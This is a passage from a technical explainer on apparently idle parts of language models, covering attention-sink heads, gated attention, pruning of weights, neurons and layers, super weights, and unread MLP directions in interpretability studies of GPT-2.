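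The figures in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated because they use the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen on the same test. The advantage over first-token attention does not depend on this choice. In three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared fixed scores and identified 8.60% of heads as removable using average output length relative to the layer, compared with 2.64% using first-token attention.

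"Inactive" is also a loose description of some of these heads. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, marking 15% of heads as inactive on MMLU requires a cut-off of 0.457, so some of the removed heads had outputs almost half as long as their layer's average. The 1% tolerance also allows about a hundred more wrong answers. Some of the heads in the 12% therefore probably have a small effect.

### Why the output reveals more than the attention

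Relative output length was the best score for eight of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. It works better than first-token attention because a sink at the first token is only one way to get a small output. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink. OLMo-2 often divides attention between two sinks, so a head may put only half its attention on the first token and still output almost nothing. A head can also produce a small output by spreading its attention over many tokens whose value vectors are all short.

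A head can also be wrongly judged idle because it attends mostly to the first token. If that token's value vector is long, the head's output is substantial, and removing the head may change the model's predictions.

Attention to the first token also depends on the length of the text, because a longer text offers more tokens to attend to. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token threshold of 0.265 on PIQA but 0.077 on MMLU, whose prompts are much longer. A head that gives the first token 8% of its attention hardly has an attention sink there. The thresholds for relative output norm were close, at 0.435 on PIQA and 0.457 on MMLU.

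(The better score has a practical drawback. It requires computing the head's output first, so skipping the head afterwards saves little work.)

### Fine-tuning and scale

Developers usually *fine-tune* a language model after its main training, for example on instructions and preferred answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the distributions of head scores hardly changed after fine-tuning, and they conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves how a model's heads behave.

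The share of removable heads was less stable. On MMLU, it rose from 8.34% to 19.54% between the base and final versions of OLMo-2-7B, but fell from 17.11% to 10.97% in Llama-3.1-8B. On PIQA and WinoGrande, the OLMo-2 share rose by only about four or five percentage points. The count probably varies this much because accuracy falls slowly as heads are removed, so a small change in the curve can greatly shift where it crosses the 1% line. The MMLU figures are weak evidence that fine-tuning makes heads idle.

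Size made little difference among the Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model differed from the smaller ones on all but two of the 12 scores, and its first-token attention was more like that of the Llama models. It was also one of three models in which first-token attention identified the most removable heads. With only one model of that size, we cannot tell whether this is a trend.

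### Idle on this input, or idle always

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each input, so their 12% is an average per input. Every head could still be needed on some input.

Guo and colleagues describe a head that is needed only for some kinds of text. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles, and setting its output to zero there barely changes the loss. On computer code from GitHub, it attends to many different tokens, and removing it makes the model's predictions much worse. A researcher who tested only on Wikipedia would call the head idle. Other heads switch on and off within a single text, such as one in Gemma 7B, cited by Ran-Milo, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text.

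Removing heads permanently is a harsher test. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their attention to the opening marker on MMLU questions, then removed the highest-ranked ones for all inputs, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. But on GSM8K, where the model writes out answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 26.3% in Gemma-3-4B and from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3-4B.

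The heads that Sok and colleagues removed from Qwen3-4B look idle on the multiple-choice tests but clearly affect performance on GSM8K. Some of them may be specialized, like Guo and colleagues' code head, and do little on MMLU questions but be needed for working through arithmetic. Small errors can also accumulate more when the model writes out an answer, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test written answers, so some of the heads in their 12% could also matter for such tasks. The damage varied between models, and Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy at the same pruning ratio.

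### Giving heads an off switch

If heads use sinks to switch off, the sinks should disappear once heads have a more direct way to do so. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by multiplying each head's output by a *gate*, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

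| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each number in each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Separate for each number, but never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

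The sink nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate that could depend on the input and could close. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that gates computed from the current token's representation eliminate sinks, while fixed gates do not. This is strong evidence that heads use sinks to switch off their output on some tokens and not on others.

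After the sinks were removed, the heads in Qiu and colleagues' best model still suppressed much of their output. The model had learned to do this by keeping most gate values close to zero.

The lower perplexity also does not prove that sinks are harmful, because the gate that could not close left the sink almost intact yet produced nearly half of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's additional nonlinearity. Removing sinks helped most clearly when they extended the models to texts much longer than those used in training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary one.

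*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence covers only contexts up to 128,000 tokens and models up to 15 billion parameters, both below what developers now deploy. Another remedy gives each head a learned *sink parameter* that absorbs attention without belonging to any token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter.

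Some sinks send an update instead of switching a head off. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. In the first kind, the value vector was close to zero, and setting it to exactly zero hardly changed the model's final representations. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector changed them much more, as expected if the heads relied on the sink to add almost nothing. The second kind had value vectors of normal size and sent much the same update to every part of the image, and setting those vectors to zero changed the representations substantially.

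When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, the average number of near-zero sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Counting sinks is therefore a poor way to estimate how many heads are idle, even after a change that removes the near-zero sinks.

### Waste, or a way to do nothing?

Evidence from training and gating suggests that heads learn to do nothing when they have nothing useful to add. A head that adds almost nothing on prose can still be essential on code, just as a word detector is useful even though it is inactive until its word appears. But a model can also have more heads than it needs. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the task contains a fixed number of features to detect, and roughly one head per feature is enough. The others can be removed with little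 loss. These surplus heads add noise because softmax forces them to attend to irrelevant tokens. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula lets their weights sum to less than one, so they add less noise.

Nobody has sorted the 12% of heads in real language models into those that are surplus and those that matter only for certain inputs. Doing so would require tracking the same heads over a wide range of text and tasks, including written answers. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) studies models that use ALiBi, a position method that penalises attention to distant tokens. It reports that giving heads stuck on the first token new starting weights, then training for a few minutes, restores working attention. It argues that these heads were unused capacity, which pruning would throw away. Restored attention does not guarantee better predictions,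 though, just as reviving dead neurons did not lower the loss of Cetin and colleagues' penalised model.

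## How much can be pruned from language models

Pruning studies often remove some parts that a language model was using, because most accept some loss of performance and many retrain the model after the cut. The share of a model that can be pruned is therefore not a good estimate of the share that is idle.

### Choosing what to cut

The simplest method, *magnitude pruning*, removes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it does not account for how strongly each weight affects the loss.

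Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by *saliency*, the estimated rise in the loss from deleting each one. Measuring every deletion separately would have taken too long, so they started from a Taylor expansion. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta w_i$, the loss changes by

$$\delta L=\sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i+\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

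Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$, $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along that weight, and $H_{ij}$ measures how changing weight $j$ alters the gradient for weight $i$. Le Cun and colleagues made three approximations. Gradients are close to zero at the end of training, so they dropped the first sum. They treated the loss as quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms. They also assumed that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, which removes the terms in $H_{ij}$. Deleting a weight means setting $\delta w_i=-w_i$, which leaves a saliency of

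$$s_i=\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2.$$

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, while Optimal Brain Damage would delete the second. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the successor Optimal Brain Surgeon, also warns that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for a low error.

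*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives. For each output of a layer, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. It clearly outperformed magnitude pruning on Llama models, without retraining.

Wanda's score is closely related to saliency. Deleting a weight $w$ that multiplies an input $x$ changes the layer's output by $wx$, so the average squared change is $w^2\,\mathbb E[x^2]$. This has the same form as the saliency $\frac12Hw^2$, but it measures the error in one layer's output instead of the model's loss. A weight can therefore score highly even if no later layer uses the output it contributes to.

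In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained again. The pruned networks often matched the full ones. This led them to propose the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to suit the task. The hypothesis does not imply that the other weights are idle after ordinary training, because the subnetwork is trained without them. Finding these subnetworks takes a lot of computation. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which plain magnitude pruning removed 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining and did as well as lottery ticket methods.

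### Removing whole layers

Removing a transformer layer is less disruptive than one might expect because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream. If a layer is removed, the stream passes unchanged to the next one. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose which layers to remove by comparing the stream before and after each layer. Their *Block Influence* score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the two vectors, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero.

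*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) also found that many deep layers could be removed. Across these and related studies, models kept over 80% of their original accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20–25% of their layers, often with little or no retraining. But any model whose accuracy fell had been using at least some of the removed layers.

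*Void in Language Models* (2025) describes the "curse of depth", one explanation for the weak effect of deep layers. Most language models rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, but add the layer's result to the unscaled stream. The stream can grow much larger with depth, so each addition changes it proportionally less. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10, the cosine similarity is about 0.995 and the Block Influence score is 0.005. The layer looks dispensable by this score, even if the small vector contains the answer to an arithmetic problem.

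*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that layers in the second half of a model contribute less than those in the first half and depend little on one another's computations. But nearly all of these later layers still matter for predicting the next token, so they are not idle.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more effective layers, but the share of layers that were effective stayed about the same. It was no higher in versions trained to reason at length, and the models did not use more layers on harder problems. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may use their depth differently.

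Which layers look redundant also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites recent work on Llama and Qwen models in which changing the objective used to rank layers substantially changed the pattern of redundancy. This would be surprising if the removable layers did nothing.

### Arithmetic and code fail first

Most of the encouraging results on layer removal come from multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared these tests with tasks in which the model writes out its answer. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers the intact models had written. One Llama model recovered about 90% of its original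 performance on classification but only 63.4% on the written tasks.

Performance fell most on mathematics and code. In a more favourable test, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 79.3% of the test problems before pruning, 0.9% after pruning, and at best 51.5% after retraining. Qwen2.5-7B went from 89.4% to 2.1% and then to 65.2%. Mistral-7B started at 46.1% and recovered to only 11.3%.

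Removing a single layer sometimes caused a sharp drop in performance, though performance on summarising news articles was mostly stable. The layers whose removal caused these drops differed between models and tasks. A few layers looked dispensable on these tasks, including some early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama.

The pruned models made basic arithmetic errors in short answers as well as long ones. One set up a word problem correctly but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Shrestha and colleagues isolated such errors with problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which require the model to produce only one digit. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning raised it to 51.1%. Pruned models also made more mistakes in closing brackets, which can stop a program from running.

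More retraining might repair this damage. Shrestha and colleagues examined a released Llama model with half its layers removed, which had been retrained by distillation from the intact model on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half the intact model's score, and still did badly on simple sums. The model's developers reported stronger results after additional training on mathematics and code, so the loss may not be permanent. Even so, if a model needs this much training to recover a skill, it was using the layers it lost.

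### Limits in specialised models

A model built for one kind of task might be expected to have many neurons to spare. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or code. They recorded how active each MLP neuron was on the model's own task and on two others, answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. They then removed the neurons that most favoured the other tasks, taking the same share from every layer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on a set of programming problems for the code models:

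| Model | Intact | 5% removed | 20% removed | 35% removed | 35% removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 93.3% | 85.7% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 82.5% | 68.9% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7B | 85.4% | 81.7% | 65.9% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8% | 47.6% | 32.9% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Siam and colleagues put the limit at 15–20% of neurons, beyond which performance falls more steeply. This limit does not hold for the small code model, which lost 15 percentage points when they removed only 5% of its neurons. The other three models lost one to four points when 5% were removed.

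These limits partly reflect the method. The score compares a neuron's activity on two kinds of text and does not measure its usefulness, so a neuron that helps with both mathematics and conversation can rank low. A better score might allow more neurons to be pruned.

Pruning also caused one kind of damage that the accuracy score did not measure. With 20% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 85.7% of the problems, but 27.5% of its responses fell into repetitive loops or failed to stop. With 30% removed, nearly all of its responses did so, although accuracy was still 68.7%. The model often reached the right answer and then kept repeating symbols.

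When Siam and colleagues reversed the order and removed the neurons most specific to the model's own task first, performance collapsed completely once about 10% were gone. The models' answers on the other two tasks changed much less. These neurons could look nearly idle if they were tested only on conversation, as Guo and colleagues' code head did on Wikipedia text.

### Attention to the wrong name

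Pruning can also make a model systematically wrong. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small without retraining and tested it on the kind of two-name sentence that Li and Janson used. The intact model ranked the recipient's name, the correct answer, above the other name 94.8% of the time.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the shortest incoming weight vectors. Accuracy at choosing between two names fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They kept all 26 attention heads known to take part in this task. One head that normally copies the correct name still copied a name, but the damaged residual stream led it to give 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one.

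Removing more neurons made the errors less systematic. With 70% of neurons removed, accuracy rose to 42.2% because the stream no longer carried enough information to favour either name strongly.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the damage to losing the largest neurons, but their procedure removes the smallest, so this explanation cannot be right as it stands. Removing a random 30% of neurons did less harm on this task, leaving accuracy at 35.6%. The low-ranked neurons evidently mattered here, possibly because the ranking ignores outgoing weights, so a neuron with small incoming weights can still have a large effect on the residual stream.

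Perplexity, a general measure of text prediction, would not have revealed the problem. On simple stories, it rose from 11.5 to 74.6 in the model that preferred the wrong name. It rose to 140.1 in a model with a random 30% of its heads removed, yet that model chose the right name twice as often.

### A different cut for every token

Much larger cuts are possible when the choice of neurons can change from token to token. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, tested a model with 1.03 billion parameters whose MLP layers, apart from the first, consist of small SwiGLU experts with 576 neurons each. For each token, Ge kept the largest activations in each expert that processed it and set the others to zero, without retraining the model.

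| Activations set to zero | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 50% | 0.0036 |
| 70% | 0.0247 |
| 80% | 0.0687 |

Zeroing half the activations raised the loss by little more than a tenth of a percent from the intact model's 2.6369. Duplication among the small activations cannot explain why the increase was so small, because they were all zeroed together.

But this experiment chose a new mask for each token and each expert instead of permanently removing half of the neurons, so a neuron that Ge zeroed on one word could be among the most active on the next. Suppose an expert has two neurons, one active only on nouns and the other only on verbs. Zeroing the smaller activation on each token never changes the output, although permanently deleting either neuron would. The sweep shows that a few neurons contribute most of the output on any given token. It does not identify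 any neuron that is idle on every token, which is the aim of a search for dead neurons.

The result also comes from a single training run, and an average loss can hide failures on particular tasks. Siam and colleagues made permanent cuts, and removing 35% of neurons badly damaged all four of their models. The two studies used different models and measures, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed entirely to the choice of mask.

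### Single weights that a model needs

Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, found that a small subset of parameters has a disproportionate effect on a language model's performance, while the vast majority have very little. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, showed that deleting a single weight, which they call a *super weight*, can leave a model unable to generate meaningful text.

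Super weights are in the matrices that project an MLP layer's neurons back into the residual stream. Each one turns the activity of one neuron into an exceptionally large value in one dimension of the stream. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 text samples and found nine weight positions that produced the largest of these values in every sample.

In five models, they also zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

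| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Too large to compute | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Too large to compute | 80.8% | 25.1% |

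In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights and saw almost no change. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But a super weight need not be one of a model's largest weights, and Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in activity instead of choosing weights by size. The five models could therefore have super weights that this test missed.

The result of randomly pruning such a model depends on luck, as in the example of a layer with ten essential units. Deleting a random 10% of Mistral-7B's weights has a one-in-ten chance of removing the one weight the whole model depends on.

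### Why a removable part may not be idle

Deleting many weights together can raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Suppose the loss depends on the total of 100 equal weights, so that changing the total by $\Delta$ raises the loss by $\frac12c\Delta^2$. Deleting one weight $w$ raises the loss by $\frac12cw^2$, so Optimal Brain Damage would predict an increase of $100\times\frac12cw^2$ for deleting them all. The true increase is $\frac12c(100w)^2$, which is 100 times the prediction, because the method ignores the off-diagonal terms $H_{ij}$. In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the predictions were good until about 30% of the weights had been deleted. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because of these terms.

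Retraining can also replace what the cut destroyed, as it did in Meyes and colleagues' image classifier. Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 60% of their network's weights with almost no loss of performance if they retrained it afterwards. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes a more extreme case in OLMo-1B. Deleting one super weight wrecked the model, but training a small patch to a single row of a weight matrix recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread that weight's function over other weights instead of relearning the original value. A test run only after the repair would have made the super weight look nearly dispensable.

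The measured damage from pruning also depends on the benchmark. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B increased its perplexity more than 4,000-fold, but the model still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. An average score can also hide the loss of a rarely needed skill, just as overall accuracy hid the damage to single classes in Zhou and colleagues' places classifier.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones in nearly all of the 17 conditions tested. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features that are each active only occasionally, to look for the same features before and after pruning. The result is evidence against the idea that pruning damages rare skills first, which one might expect because methods that measure activity on sample text give little weight to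 anything that seldom occurs there. However, the model may not be able to use a surviving feature, just as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 survived pruning but copied the wrong name.

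## Directions in MLP layers that nothing downstream reads

A standard MLP layer has many directions that no later part of the model reads. They follow from the layer's shape, so training cannot remove them. Pruning cannot remove them either, because each one mixes thousands of neurons.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands a token's 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons, then multiplies the neurons' activations by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get 768 numbers again. The rest of the model receives only this product. A matrix with 768 rows has rank at most 768, so its null space has at least $3{,}072-768=2{,}304$ dimensions. Moving the activations along any direction in the null space doesn't change the layer's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these matrices have full rank, so the null space has exactly 2,304 dimensions, three quarters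 of the activation space.

An MLP layer can have unread directions even if none of its neurons are idle. Suppose two neurons feed one output, each with a weight of 1. Raising one activation by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ is unread, but deleting either neuron would change the output whenever that neuron is active. The unread dimensions are also not spare capacity, because the layer can use all 3,072 neurons to compute different nonlinear functions of its input. It has unread directions only because it then adds those functions together into fewer numbers.

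Training can change which directions are unread. Let $h$ be the neurons' activations on one example and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A step of gradient descent changes $W_{\text{out}}v$ by $-\eta\,(h\cdot v)\,g$, so if the activations vary along an unread direction $v$ in a way that would lower the loss, $W_{\text{out}}$ starts to read $v$. Training can bring an active but unread neuron into use this way. The null space then no longer contains $v$, but it still has at least 2,304 dimensions because the rank of $W_{\text{out}}$ cannot exceed 768. Weight decay doesn't change the null space, since it multiplies the whole matrix by one factor.

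The loss doesn't penalize activity along unread directions either. Its gradient with respect to the activations is $W_{\text{out}}^{\top}g$, and the component of this along an unread direction $v$ is $(W_{\text{out}}v)\cdot g=0$. Activations can therefore vary a lot in the null space and carry information there that the model never uses (decodable but unused information has its own section).

The residual stream is different because many parts of the model read it. GPT-2 small has layers 0 to 11, so three layers read the stream after layer 8. Each of their 36 attention heads computes a query from 64 weighted sums of the stream's 768 numbers, for a total of 2,304 sums, three times the minimum needed to cover every direction. Makelov and colleagues checked the trained weights and found that every direction is read by at least one of these queries. Later parts may still read some directions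 very weakly, which matters for certain neurons in the next section.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Let $M(x)$ be a model's output on input $x$, and let $M_{U\leftarrow u}(x)$ be its output when an experimenter sets the activation's component in some subspace $U$ to the value $u$. Makelov and colleagues call $U$ *causally disconnected* if

$$M_{U\leftarrow u}(x)=M(x)\quad\text{for every }u\in U$$

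on every input. The null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ is an example. They call $U$ *dormant* if $M_{U\leftarrow u_y}(x)\approx M(x)$ for nearly all pairs of inputs $x$ and $y$ from the data, where $u_y$ is the component's natural value on $y$, but some other value of $u$ would change the output substantially. A dormant direction therefore looks idle under resample ablation, and it can still have a large effect if an experimenter pushes it outside its usual range.

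Neither kind of direction affects the output on natural inputs. But an experimenter who patches along a mixture of the two can change the output. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and no nonlinearity. It computes $h=x\,w_1$ and then $y=w_2\cdot h$, with

$$w_1=(1,0,1),\qquad w_2=(0,2,1).$$

On input $x$ the hidden activations are $(x,0,x)$, and the output is $0\cdot x+2\cdot0+1\cdot x=x$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has an outgoing weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is always zero but has an outgoing weight of 2, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ contributes to the output.

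Now take $x=1$, which gives activations $(1,0,1)$, and patch in values from $x'=5$, which gives $(5,0,5)$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one replaces only the component along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v.$$

For $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the two components are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$. Multiplying their difference, $4/\sqrt2$, by $v$ gives $(2,2,0)$. The patched activations are therefore $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$.

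| Direction patched | Activations after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ works as well as patching $h_3$, even though it doesn't change $h_3$. The two inputs differ along this direction because of $h_1$, and the patch affects the output through $h_2$. It sets $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces.

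In general, suppose $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with a disconnected direction and the rest of $v$ lies along a dormant direction. If the two inputs differ by $\Delta$ along the disconnected direction, patching moves the activation by $\Delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ along the dormant one. This shift is largest at 45°, where it equals $\Delta/2$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 4, so the shift is 2.

### A direction in GPT-2 that shifts the answer

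An optimiser can find such a mixture, though an experimenter would have little reason to try one by hand. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a subspace that, when patched, changes the model's answer in a chosen way. Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary".

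Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. MLP layer 8 sits between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues searched for a single direction that carries the position signal, once among the neurons of MLP layer 8 and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched along each direction between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, and measured the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. A reduction of 100% would mean that the model favors neither name on average, and a negative reduction means that patching raised the probability of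 the right name relative to the wrong one. They also measured *interchange accuracy*, which is how often patching made the wrong name the model's top prediction. None of the names, objects, places or sentence templates in the test prompts were used in the search.

| What they patched | MLP layer 8: reduction in logit difference | MLP layer 8: interchange accuracy | Residual stream: reduction in logit difference | Residual stream: interchange accuracy |
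|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP layer, removing the unread part of the learned direction eliminates most of the effect, even though the unread part has no effect alone. The two parts have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the even split that the formula predicts. The activations also differ much more between the two name orders along the unread part than along the readable one. One would expect these results if the learned direction combines a disconnected direction with a nearly dormant one.

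The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when Makelov and colleagues remove its unread part. Every residual-stream direction is read by something downstream, so "unread" in those columns means unread by the queries of the three main heads that copy the name. The learned direction is also similar to the one that most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the names (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

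Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the MLP's learned weights matter. They generated a random MLP whose output had the same size as the real one's, and searched its neurons for a direction. They left the real layer in place and added to its output only the change that patching made in the random layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching the direction in the trained layer had. Because a random layer has learned nothing about names, finding such a direction in a trained layer is not evidence that the layer has learned about them.

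A larger subspace doesn't avoid the problem. With 100 dimensions instead of one, the reduction in the MLP layer rose to 62%, but it fell to 17% when the readable and unread parts of each dimension were patched independently.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer between two parts that communicate through the residual stream. The layer has a disconnected direction because it receives the signal as part of its input, and its nonlinearity roughly preserves the separation between the two cases, including within the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$. Since $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, some combination of neurons can write to any direction in the stream, including the one that the later parts read, and this combination gives the dormant direction.

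The same mechanism may explain why ROME, a method that changes a single fact by slightly changing $W_{\text{out}}$, can succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by suppressing the activation along one direction. Removing the part of that direction that nothing downstream reads eliminated nearly all of the effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact.

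### Is an unread component a sign of error?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They agree that these directions will be common in MLP layers but regard them as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

Their main argument is geometric. Real inputs produce only some of a layer's possible activations, and in the toy network the activations they produce lie on the line through $(1,0,1)$. This line need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next weights, and only a tenth of the squared length of $(1,0,1)$ lies in directions those weights read. If activations on real inputs generally extend into unread directions, a direction that describes them will often have an unread part too.

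Wu and colleagues apply the readable-part test to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues say carries the signal. $h_3$ splits into an unread part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a readable part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from $x'=5$ into $x=1$ along all of $h_3$ gives 5, but patching with the readable part alone gives 1.8, so the test makes the network's true direction look like an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length one. If we rescale the readable part to length one, the patched activations are $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, which seems to be a mistake.

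However, the correction does not fix the test in the toy network, where the output is a single number and so only one direction, $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, is readable. The readable part of the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ is this same direction after rescaling, so the misleading direction also passes. Without rescaling, both fail, and the true direction does worse (1.8 compared with 2.6). The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the example meant to illustrate it. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 readable dimensions, but a large unread part is not enough reason to reject a direction.

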